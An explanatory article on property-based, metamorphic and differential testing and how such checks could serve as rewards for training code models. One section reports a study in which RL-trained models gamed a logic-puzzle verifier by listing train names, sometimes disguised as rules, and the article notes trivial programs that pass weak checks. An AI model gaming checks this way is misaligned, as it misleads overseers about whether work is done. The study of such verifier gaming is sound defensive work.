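A postcondition is a rule for how the output must relate to the input. It can be complete, like the ordered permutation for sorting. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, it is enough to check that the result is in the list and that no item is larger. A postcondition can also look complete when it isn't. De Oliveira and colleagues quote a test from a Google project for a function that merges two dictionaries, which are tables of keys and values. The test checks that the result contains every entry from the second dictionary, and every entry from the first unless the second has replaced its value. It doesn't check for extra entries, so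 a merge that also adds a stray key passes.

An invariant is a condition that an operation must preserve. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a binary search tree, which stores smaller values to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. Inserting a value must preserve that order. A faulty insertion function that does nothing also preserves it, because this invariant, like most invariants, constrains the output without determining it.

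A round-trip test applies an operation and then its inverse, and checks that the original value comes back. For example, decoding an encoded text should return the text. This rules out any encoder that gives two texts the same code, but if the task is compression, a program that copies its input unchanged when encoding and decoding still passes without compressing anything.

The last kind is agreement with a simple model, a second program that does the same job in a simpler way. For example, Tanaka and colleagues check a function that finds the largest number in a list by comparing its output with the last item of the sorted list. If the model is right, this check fully determines the correct output for every input tested. Like exact match, though, it rejects correct outputs that differ from the model's when a problem has several.

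A model helps only if it is simpler than the program under test. In slides on the same tutorial, Hughes points out that code to predict the reverse of a list is no easier to write than the reversing function itself, and that the tester will probably make the same mistakes in both. Claessen and Hughes suggest using a slower version that is obviously correct as the model. Its speed matters little when the test inputs are small.

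De Oliveira and colleagues classified 367 tests from open-source projects that use the Hypothesis testing library. The most common kind, at 30%, compared the program with a trusted implementation. Tests of invariants made up 17%, tests of results that are easier to verify than to compute made up 16%, and round-trip tests made up 14%. About 4% checked only that the program didn't crash.

Partial properties can still find real faults. Maaz and colleagues built an agent from a language model and used it to test whether a random-number function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, returned only non-negative values, as its distribution requires. The function sometimes returned negative values, and the maintainers accepted a fix. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) measured how well existing tests found mutations, which are small faults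 that researchers insert on purpose. Tests for exceptions, types and membership in a collection were over 19 times more effective than other kinds. Crude properties can therefore catch many faults, although an answer of the correct type can still be wrong.

### How many inputs find a fault?

Let p be the probability that the generator draws an input on which the program breaks the property. One input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding the fault is therefore:

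1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per input, p | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 300 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

If a fault affects a small fraction p of random inputs, it takes about 3/p inputs to find it with 95% probability. A fault that affects 1% of inputs therefore takes about 300 inputs to find, while one that affects one in a million takes about three million. At 300 inputs per program, checking five million programs would take 1.5 billion runs.

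Many testers use far fewer than 300 inputs. De Oliveira and colleagues found that 10 was the most common choice among Hypothesis tests that set their own number. Ten inputs would find a fault that 1% of inputs trigger less than a tenth of the time. Ravi and Coblenz report that tests found 76% of the mutations they detected within the first 20 inputs. This suggests that the faults were mostly common ones, since 20 inputs find a 1% fault only 18% of the time. The 76% figure leaves out mutations that no test found, so it doesn't show that 20 inputs are enough.

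The formula assumes that p is the same for every input. QuickCheck starts with small inputs and gradually makes them larger, so p can change during a run. The probability that the whole run misses is then the product of the probabilities of a miss on each input.

In reinforcement learning, the formula also describes noise in the reward. If each check draws new inputs, a program that fails on 1% of inputs passes a 300-input check about one time in 20, so two identical copies can get different rewards. Fixing the random seed gives both copies the same reward, but the check then misses the same faults every time.

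### Why the input distribution matters

The probability p depends on how the generator draws inputs, so it can differ from the share of all possible inputs that expose the fault. For example, under the two complete conditions, the sorting program that removes duplicates fails on exactly those lists that contain a repeated number. The first integer generator that Claessen and Hughes show draws numbers from −20 to 20. About 70% of ten-item lists from that range contain a repeat, so a few inputs will expose the fault. If the generator draws uniformly from all 32-bit integers, only about one ten-item list in 95 million contains a repeat, and 300 inputs will almost certainly miss the fault.

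The property affects p too. If the tester compares sets instead of checking for a permutation, p is 0 with either generator.

Preconditions skew the distribution of test inputs, and this is easy to overlook. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list by drawing random lists and discarding those that weren't in order. QuickCheck reported 100 passes, but when they recorded the lengths, only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element. Short lists are much more likely to be in order by chance, and a random list of ten different numbers is in order only about once in 3.6 million draws. An insertion function that works only on lists of at most one element could easily pass most of these tests.

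Discarding invalid inputs works even worse for graphs. Suppose the generator for the scheduling problem tosses a coin to decide whether to draw each possible edge, in each direction. With four tasks, 13% of the graphs have no cycle. With ten tasks, about one in 300 million has none, so the library would almost never find a valid input. Pierce (2022) tells programmers that this kind of rejection doesn't work. It is better to build valid inputs directly, for example by starting from a hidden order of the tasks.

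Even valid inputs can be too easy. Claessen and Hughes tested a program for unification, which looks for values of the variables in two expressions that make the expressions equal. Most of their properties applied only when unification succeeded. Two random expressions rarely match unless one is a bare variable, in which case they almost always match. Every property passed, but over 95% of the usable tests were of this trivial kind. Claessen and Hughes then generated one expression and replaced random parts of it with variables in two different ways, which usually produces a pair that can match. This reduced the share of trivial tests to between 20% and 25%.

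Hand-picked examples can catch some faults that property tests miss. Tanaka and colleagues had a language model write both property tests and example tests for 16 faulty programs. Each kind found 11 of the faults, and together they found 13, so each found two that the other missed. The sample is too small to show that the two kinds are equally effective. In Hypothesis, a tester can combine the two by adding particular inputs that every run must include.

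### Why properties and generators are hard to write

Goldstein and colleagues interviewed developers at Jane Street, a financial firm that uses property-based testing heavily. In 16 of the 30 interviews, developers said that writing specifications slowed them down. One said the most common failure was not knowing which properties to test. Another could judge a single output at a glance but found it hard to turn that judgement into a rule. Hidden state, such as a variable that changes between calls, made this even harder.

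These were mostly experienced users who liked the method, and the researchers found only two critics to interview, so newcomers may well struggle more. A contest problem removes part of the difficulty because its statement already gives the allowed inputs and the conditions the output must meet.

The property can also be wrong. Claessen and Hughes found errors in the specification of their unification program, but none in the program. They had assumed that a substitution, which replaces variables with expressions, would change nothing when applied a second time. This is false when a variable's replacement leads back to the same variable. Getting the specification right took perhaps more work than writing the program. Maaz and colleagues' agent assumed that a date library's Easter function should always return a Sunday. For one of the older calendars it sometimes didn't, and the maintainers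 replied that this was intended. If a mistaken property like this were used as a reward, it would penalise correct programs.

Generators cause at least as much trouble. In 17 of the interviews, developers needed inputs that met a precondition. Many of these inputs, such as valid postal addresses or well-formed documents, almost never arise by chance. Some developers called writing generators tedious or high-effort. Outside the firm, De Oliveira and colleagues found that 37% of 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow concerned generating data, more than any other topic. *Beginner's Luck* (2016) notes that writing a generator for complicated preconditions can be a research contribution in itself.

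A poor generator is also hard to notice, because the test still passes. In 11 of the interviews, developers admitted they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. One recalled a bug that reached published code because the generator never produced the case they had in mind.

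## How does metamorphic testing check a program?

Metamorphic testing runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are consistent. If two outputs contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The method therefore doesn't need a known answer, unlike a special judge for shortest paths, which needs the jury's answer to rule out a shorter path. The law for reversing two joined lists is already a test of this kind, because it compares three runs of the same function.

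*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to learn more from tests that a program has already passed. One of its examples is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly returns position 6 for 25, so checking that output cannot reveal a bug. The tester then has the program look for the numbers on either side, 18 in position 5 and 40 in position 7. It finds neither, because it skips one item too many whenever it moves to the right-hand half.

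### The metamorphic relation

Chen and colleagues explain the method through examples and don't define it in general. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, define a metamorphic relation as a set R of allowed combinations of inputs and outputs:

R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, where n ≥ 2

X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs and n is the number of runs. If the program is correct, its n inputs and n outputs always form a combination in R. For two runs of a program f, the if-then form that Xu, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *MR-Scout*, use is easier to read:

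if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂), then Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a source input, x₁, by hand or with a generator.
2. Run the program on x₁.
3. Build a follow-up input, x₂, from x₁ and, if useful, from the output of the first run.
4. Run the program on x₂.
5. Check whether the outputs satisfy Rₒ. If they don't, the program has a fault.

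Nobody has to supply a correct output, so one relation can check any number of automatically generated inputs, as Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*. Each test needs at least two runs of the program.

### Swapping the ends and doubling the lengths

We can reuse the graph from the shortest-path checker, with edges 1–2 (length 4), 2–4 (2), 1–4 (6), 1–3 (5) and 3–4 (3). This time the program prints only the distance. Every edge works in both directions, so swapping the start and the end must leave the distance unchanged. Doubling every edge length must double the distance.

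Chen and colleagues use the swap to expose a fault in a standard shortest-path program. The program keeps a table of the shortest distance found so far to each point. When it finds a new route to a point, it should update the table only if the new route is shorter, but the faulty version always updates it.

Suppose the faulty program has to find the shortest distance from point 2 to point 1. The table starts with 4 for point 1 and 2 for point 4, the lengths of the two edges at point 2. The program moves to the nearer point, 4, and finds that the route through it to point 1 has length 2 + 6 = 8, so it replaces the correct 4 with 8. It then moves to point 3, at distance 5, finds that the route through it has length 5 + 5 = 10, replaces the 8 with 10, and returns 10. In the other direction, point 2 is the nearest point to point 1, so the program returns 4 before overwriting anything. The two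 answers differ, which exposes the fault.

Doubling the edge lengths can't expose this fault on any graph. It doesn't change which point is nearest, so the program makes the same choices and its wrong answer doubles too. Doubling does catch a program that counts edges instead of adding up their lengths, a fault the swap always misses.

| Program | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2, lengths doubled | Swap | Doubling |
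|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 | 8 | Holds | Holds |
| Always updates the table | 4 | 10 | 8 | Broken | Holds |
| Counts edges | 1 | 1 | 1 | Holds | Broken |
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Holds | Holds |
| Finds the longest route | 10 | 10 | 20 | Holds | Holds |

Whether a relation exposes a bug also depends on the source input. Between points 1 and 4, the program that always updates its table returns 8 in both directions, because it replaces the correct 6 with the length of the route through point 3. The swap relation holds even though both answers are wrong.

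### Why relations need an anchor

A program that always returns 0 passes both tests on every graph, so testing more graphs won't expose it. This is a serious weakness in a training reward because such a program is easy to write. If seven of the eight programs in a group are real attempts that fail, and the eighth always returns 0, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65.

A metamorphic relation is only a necessary condition for correctness, so some incorrect programs may satisfy it too. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) add in *Gimitest* that many relations reveal few faults because they test something trivial or define a violation too loosely.

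A check built from relations therefore needs at least one input whose correct output is known. One example is a graph with a single edge of length 5. The distance between its ends is 5, so a program that always returns 0 fails. The distance from a point to itself is also known, but that program would pass because the correct answer is 0.

The program that finds the longest route passes the single-edge test too, because there is only one route. But it violates another relation, that adding an edge can never increase the shortest distance. When edge 1–3 is added, the length it returns for the route from 1 to 2 rises from 8 to 10. *GenMorph* (2023), a method for generating relations automatically, produces several relations with different input changes because a single one rarely covers every input.

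Some relations determine the answer completely once they have an anchor. Suppose all edge lengths are positive and every point can reach the destination. From any point x other than the destination, the distance must equal the smallest value, over x's neighbours v, of:

length of the edge from x to v + distance from v to the destination

For point 1 and destination 4, the three values are 4 + 2 through point 2, 6 + 0 directly, and 5 + 3 through point 3, so the smallest is 6. If a program satisfies this relation at every point, and returns 0 for the distance from the destination to itself, all its distances to that destination are correct. Suppose we start at x and keep moving to the neighbour that gives the smallest value. The program's answer drops by the length of each edge until it reaches 0 at the destination, so the answer for x is the length of a real path. No path from x can be shorter,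 because along any path each point's answer is at most the length of the next edge plus the next point's answer.

This check still needs the anchor, because a program that adds 7 to every distance, including the distance from the destination to itself, satisfies the relation. The full check also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a run from every point. For a graph with 100,000 points, a tester would probably check a random sample and accept that the sample may miss faults.

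### Relations that reject correct programs

A mistaken relation produces false negatives. The swap relation is wrong for a road network with one-way streets, where the way back may be longer. Even when the edges work in both directions, Chen and colleagues note that only the length has to stay the same. The paths 1 4 and 1 2 4 are equally short, so a correct program may print one of them from 1 to 4 and the reverse of the other from 4 to 1.

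Testers can also misjudge the effect of renaming. Suppose a tester takes the scheduling problem, swaps the names of tasks 1 and 3 and of tasks 2 and 4, and expects the same swap in the output. The edge from 1 to 2 becomes the edge from 3 to 4 and vice versa, so the graph doesn't change. If the input always lists its edges in numerical order, the two inputs are identical, and a deterministic program that printed 1 2 3 4 will print it again, but the relation requires 3 4 1 2. No deterministic program can pass this test, because the swap changes all six valid orders. Running the special judge on both outputs would be safer.

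### Renaming the trains in a logic puzzle

Renaming is a good test when names should have no effect on the result. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used it in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* to study puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logic program that explains the labels using the trains' attributes. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car.

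The same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing the model's answer with a stored rule would reject correct answers. The usual checker runs the answer on the trains and tests only whether the resulting labels are correct. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. It also accepts an answer that merely lists the labels, such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", although the puzzle asks for a pattern in the attributes.

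Their isomorphic verifier runs the same answer on a renamed copy of the puzzle. For example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, but red stays red. The red-car rule still produces the right labels, while the list fails because the copy contains no train0. The renamed puzzle is the follow-up input, and the metamorphic relation is that the labels must stay the same. The labels given in the puzzle are the anchor.

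Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one. These are some of the results for models that they believe had reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards:

| Model | Hard puzzles solved | Shortcuts on 250 hard puzzles | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
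|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano took a shortcut on 74% of the hard puzzles. The extensional checker would have accepted about 77% of its answers to the hard puzzles, although the model solved only 3% of them. Some models' answers listed the trains openly, while others disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1", with more car names in between.

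Eight models that Helff and colleagues believe did not have this kind of training took no shortcuts. The comparison is suggestive, but OpenAI does not disclose how it trained its models, so their grouping is an assumption. The training does not always lead to shortcuts. GPT-5 took only four, and both sizes of Olmo 3 took none. Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning under the same set-up, took 13, a small number but in the expected direction.

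The training experiment is better evidence of a cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding each with a different verifier. With the extensional reward, the two verifiers' scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the final gap was about 3.5 points on a scale up to 10. With the isomorphic reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The extensional verifier's mistake was therefore what Gupta and Joshi call an exploitable false positive, one that the policy can learn to trigger.

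The near-zero gap shows that the isomorphic verifier stopped the model from listing names. It is weaker evidence that the model learned general rules, because the same verifier was used both to reward the model and to measure true success. An answer could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one's cars in full, and both verifiers would accept it because renaming doesn't change the descriptions. Checking the rules on trains the model has never seen would be a better test. The new names also need to be unpredictable, or a policy could learn to list them alongside the old ones.

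The study covers one family of puzzles, and the experiment has one training run per verifier. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other kinds of reasoning or to larger models.

### Which coding tasks have strong relations?

A strong relation fixes exactly how the output changes, and its input changes can lead from an anchor (an input with a known output) to every other input. Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, give a slightly weaker relation for counting the odd numbers in a list. Adding even numbers must leave the count unchanged, and adding odd numbers must raise it. A program that returns twice the correct count passes, because the relation doesn't fix the size of the increase. If each added odd number also had to raise the count by exactly 1, and an empty list had to give 0, only a correct program could satisfy the relations for every list, because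 any list can be built by adding numbers one at a time.

Their relation for a grading program is much weaker, requiring only that a higher score never gets a worse grade. A program passes even if it gives everyone an A or sets every grade boundary ten points too high.

Mathematical tasks tend to have the strongest relations. Moving a shape leaves its area unchanged, and doubling its width and height multiplies the area by four. Graph problems, sorting and searching also have many relations. Metamorphic testing also suits checksums, which are short codes that reveal whether data has changed. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from a compression library that checks that a checksum computed piece by piece equals the checksum of the whole.

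Tests of ordinary software also contain metamorphic relations. Xu and colleagues found more than 11,000 such tests in 701 open-source projects, though the developers may not have thought of them that way. One test puts an item on a stack, takes the top item off and checks that it is the same one. Another checks that bold text is at least as wide as plain text. This is a weak condition, because a program that gives all text the same width would pass.

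Tasks that follow arbitrary conventions have few useful relations. If a program converts country names to two-letter codes, knowing one country's code barely helps to predict another's. A company's discount rules may allow little more than "a larger order never costs less", and even that can be false if a discount starts at a certain size. A cryptographic hash function is an extreme case, because its designers want any change to the input to change the output unpredictably. Known input-output pairs are a better test for all of these.

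Relations are also less reliable when the output is ordinary language. Terragni and his colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, reviewed 937 of the violations by hand, and found that only about 62% were real faults. Some were false alarms because rewording the input had changed its meaning, or because two different outputs were both acceptable. Terragni expects fewer false alarms for code, where compilers and tests can help compare outputs.

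Someone who knows the task usually has to come up with the relations. Language models can draft them, but in their study, Qian and colleagues judged nearly a quarter of the drafts inapplicable.

### Relations as a reward for writing programs

No published study appears to have used metamorphic relations as the reward for training a language model to write ordinary programs. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends execution-based rewards for code generation, using feedback from compilers or unit tests. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) applies metamorphic relations to the task description, rewording it before a model writes the code. *SemRep* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and rewards a model for rewriting a program without changing its behaviour on a set of tests. This reward compares two programs, whereas a metamorphic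 relation compares runs of the same program.

The nearest precedent outside logic puzzles is Sobania and colleagues' work, which used genetic programming. This method keeps a population of programs, here 1,000, and repeatedly alters and recombines those that do best on the tests. Sobania and colleagues replaced some of the labelled examples, which have known outputs, with metamorphic tests on random inputs. They ran each setting 100 times and measured how often the best program from each run passed all 1,000 unseen tests. The third task was to classify a number as small, large or neither.

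| Task | 25 labelled | 25 labelled, 175 metamorphic | 100 labelled | 100 labelled, 100 metamorphic | 200 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count odd numbers | 28% | 20% | 64% | 59% | 81% |
| Assign a grade | 4% | 14% | 23% | 33% | 45% |
| Small or large | 2% | 7% | 35% | 29% | 43% |

The metamorphic tests helped with grading, even though the relations for that task were weak, but they made success at counting less likely. Sobania and colleagues gave more weight to the number of runs that succeeded on the unseen tests divided by the number that succeeded in training. The metamorphic tests improved this ratio in seven of nine comparisons, partly because fewer runs succeeded in training. On all three tasks, 200 labelled examples produced more successful programs than any mixture of labelled and metamorphic tests totalling 200.

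## How does differential testing check a program?

Where metamorphic testing compares runs of one program, differential testing compares two or more programs on the same input.

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes several years of using the method on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. All C compilers are supposed to follow the same published standard, so each can serve as a check on the others. The test works as follows:

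1. A generator writes a random C program.
2. Each compiler translates it, and a computer runs each translation.
3. If all the outputs agree, the system discards the test.
4. If the outputs differ, or if the compiler under test crashes or never finishes, the system saves the test.
5. A tester shortens the saved program and works out whether it exposes a bug.

One compiler refused the valid expression 1==1==1, and another crashed on the number 1E1000.

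The last step needs a person because two correct compilers can disagree. The C standard does not specify the result of some operations, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has. When a difference appeared, McKeeman's system rebuilt the same program with a check around every arithmetic operation and discarded the test if a check failed. A tester still had to examine the remaining differences. A training run has to turn the difference itself into a reward, without a tester's review.

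### Where the second program comes from

The second program can be a reference that the tester trusts. The check accepts a candidate f if f(x) = g(x) for every test input x, where g is the reference. This is exact match, except that the reference computes its answers on demand, so the tester can use as many inputs as time allows. EvalPlus, an extended version of two popular sets of coding problems, works this way. According to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the inputs EvalPlus adds expose failures that the original tests missed. Rewards for GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, also tend to rely on a reference.

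A reference can also be slow. Contest programmers often write a brute-force program that tries every possibility, then compare its output with their fast solution's on thousands of small random inputs, which they call stress testing. Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A plausible fast program always takes the largest coin that fits. It agrees with brute force on every amount from 1 to 5. For 6, it uses three coins (4 + 1 + 1), while brute force finds two (3 + 3), so the fast program is wrong.

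Like the slow models used in property-based testing, brute force is easy to trust but limits the size of the inputs. Trying every order of 10 tasks takes 3.6 million attempts, and 20 tasks would take more than two quintillion. Small inputs miss some faults. For example, a program that keeps a running total in a 32-bit integer works until the total passes about 2.1 billion, which a list of ten small numbers never reaches. A reward therefore also needs some large inputs, with expected answers from a source other than brute force. In training, the slow program has to run only once per input, because its answers can be reused to check every candidate program on the same inputs.

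Differential testing is much older than language models. *An Effective Test Strategy* describes comparing a program with a simulation of it on random sequences of operations. Testers could repeat a sequence exactly to track down a bug. Building the test took much less time than designing and writing the program.

The third option is to compare the candidates with one another, without a trusted program. AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest-programming system from 2022, generated huge numbers of programs for each problem and kept those that passed the example tests. It then ran them on new inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups. This assumes that correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in different ways. CodeT, published soon afterwards, had the model write tests with expected outputs as well as the programs. It grouped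 the programs that passed the same tests and preferred large groups that passed many tests.

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several successors. Samadi and colleagues (2026) used large-scale sampling and clustering to reach a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics with openly available models. Other work from 2026, including a majority-voting method by Launer and colleagues and a system called ZeroCoder, uses such signals both to choose among a model's programs and to train the model.

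### When the reference's habits become the standard

A reference program has its own way of breaking ties, ordering items and wording error messages. Comparing outputs directly turns these choices into requirements, which produces the same kind of false negatives as exact match. More random inputs make this worse, because each one is another chance for a correct candidate to break a tie differently.

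Choices of this kind can be hard to spot even in numerical code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write a missile-defence program from a specification used in a famous 1980s experiment, then compared each version with a Python reference. Two of the program's conditions test whether an angle falls outside a given range around 180 degrees. The reference measured the angle on the inside of the corner, while some versions written by a Gemini model measured it the other way round. The two methods always agree in exact arithmetic.

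The specification, however, requires a comparison with a relative tolerance, which depends on the size of the numbers. Suppose the tolerance is one part in a million, the limit for the inside angle is 1 radian, and the actual angle is 0.000003 radians below it. The gap is three parts in a million, so the reference counts the angle as smaller than the limit. Measured the other way, the angle and the limit are both about 5.28 radians, and the same gap is only 0.57 parts in a million, so the candidate counts them as equal. The reference marks the candidate as wrong, though Ron and colleagues consider the specification ambiguous on this point.

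### Comparing what matters

One fix is to normalise both outputs before comparing them. If N is the normalising function, the check accepts f when N(f(x)) = N(g(x)). McKeeman did this by printing decimal numbers to only a few significant digits, which hid differences caused by rounding. Sorting both outputs works when a problem asks for a set of items in any order.

A normalising step has to give all correct outputs the same form and must not give that form to any wrong one. Rounding doesn't quite manage the first part. Two almost equal results, 0.12349 and 0.12351, become 0.123 and 0.124 when rounded to three decimals, so a tolerance is safer. Sorting fails badly on the second part if the order matters. Here is what happens in the scheduling problem when the reference prints 1 2 3 4:

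| Candidate's output | Valid order? | Direct comparison | Comparison after sorting | Special judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 4 1 2 | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 1 4 3 | No | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The better repair here is to run the special judge on both outputs, since no simple normalising step works. If the judge accepts both, the difference is harmless. If it accepts only the reference's output, the candidate is wrong. If it accepts only the candidate's, the reference or the judge is wrong, and if it accepts neither, the input may be invalid. With a good special judge, the reference matters mainly for problems that ask for a best answer.

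### Patches that differ from the developers' own

A contest problem states its conditions precisely enough for someone to write a special judge, but requests to change real software often don't. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such requests, called issues, from open-source Python projects. A model reads an issue and edits the project's code, and the benchmark accepts the edit, or patch, if it passes certain tests written by the project's developers. Each task also includes the developers' own patch, which can serve as a reference.

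Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that the benchmark had accepted from three coding systems. They first ran every test in each project, whereas the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. The full set of tests showed that 68 of the patches had broken something.

PatchDiff is a tool that looks for differences in behavior between a patch and the developers' version. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, then gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to rule out tests that fail at random. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 30%. The developers' full set of tests had missed the difference in 215 of those 260 patches.

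Finding such differences takes a deliberate search. On 133 of the patches, two existing test generators found none, though they often failed to produce any test at all. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of those patches. Patches for which PatchDiff found nothing may still differ from the reference.

Wang, Pradel and Liu next took a sample of 77 of the 260 patches and tried to decide by hand whether each was correct:

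| Verdict | Patches | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | Broke another feature, or fixed only some cases |
| Correct | 4 | The test used an invalid input, or the developers' patch included an unrelated change |
| Uncertain | 51 | The issue didn't say which behaviour was wanted |

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a user created them with a certain setting switched off. The patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

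One uncertain case was a patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure's canvas couldn't be saved. The model's patch left the canvas out, so the figure loaded without one, which is a common solution. In the developers' version, the canvas was still available after loading, but the person who reported the issue had asked only for the crash to stop.

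### What the uncertain patches mean for a reward

Suppose a training run gave a reward of 0 to every patch that differed from the developers'. In this sample, it would correctly reject 22 patches and wrongly reject at least 4, or 55 if all the uncertain patches were acceptable. Between 5% and 71% of the rejections would therefore be wrong, which is too wide a range to tell whether such a reward would help. Ignoring the differences isn't safe either, because the 22 incorrect patches would then get full reward.

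More tests won't narrow the range. The reviewers had the issue, the project, both patches and a test showing exactly how the patches differed, but they still couldn't decide because they didn't know what the developers wanted. If the reward penalises these patches anyway, it trains the policy to guess the developers' unstated preferences. That could sometimes be useful, since a good programmer picks up a project's habits, but the penalty only adds noise when the project contains no evidence of what they preferred.

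It makes more sense to have someone decide which output is correct when the programs differ. If the issue or the project's existing behaviour shows which one is, the test can join the permanent test set and check later candidates too. If nothing does, the run can leave that test out of the reward. Someone has to make this decision only once per test, rather than for every candidate.

In their later audit of the evidence, Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish finding a discrepancy from judging that a patch is wrong. The PatchDiff study's best-known estimate is that incorrect patches inflate the three systems' success rates by about 6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues are cautious about this estimate because it assumes that the sample of 77 represents all 260. It also counts none of the uncertain patches as incorrect.

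Their audit includes two further cases in which tests took the reference too literally. In an older study of patches for Java programs, automatically generated tests disagreed with 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of the labels were mistaken and six of the tests were false alarms. The developers of SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, checked their additions and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests. (SWEPatchTest, a newer benchmark, judges tests against several correct patches for this reason.)

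### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

A second weakness of comparing programs is that they can agree on a wrong output. Engineers once hoped to build very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. Some also proposed testing two versions without known answers, assuming that an output was correct if both produced it. If two programs fail independently, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they both fail on the same input with probability p₁ × p₂, which is tiny when both programs rarely fail.

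*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested "gold" program.

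Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to coincide on about 0.3 inputs (323 × 936 / 1,000,000), but version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 got wrong.

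Some of the shared mistakes were reasoning errors that many people might make. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when precision is limited.

Two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers. The experiment counted a version as failing if any of its 241 output values was wrong. When the output is a single yes or no, though, two programs that are both wrong must agree.

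### Language models share mistakes too

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Most of the faulty versions made the same geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains them. If the given radius is 6, the faulty versions wrongly answer no. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several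 agents.

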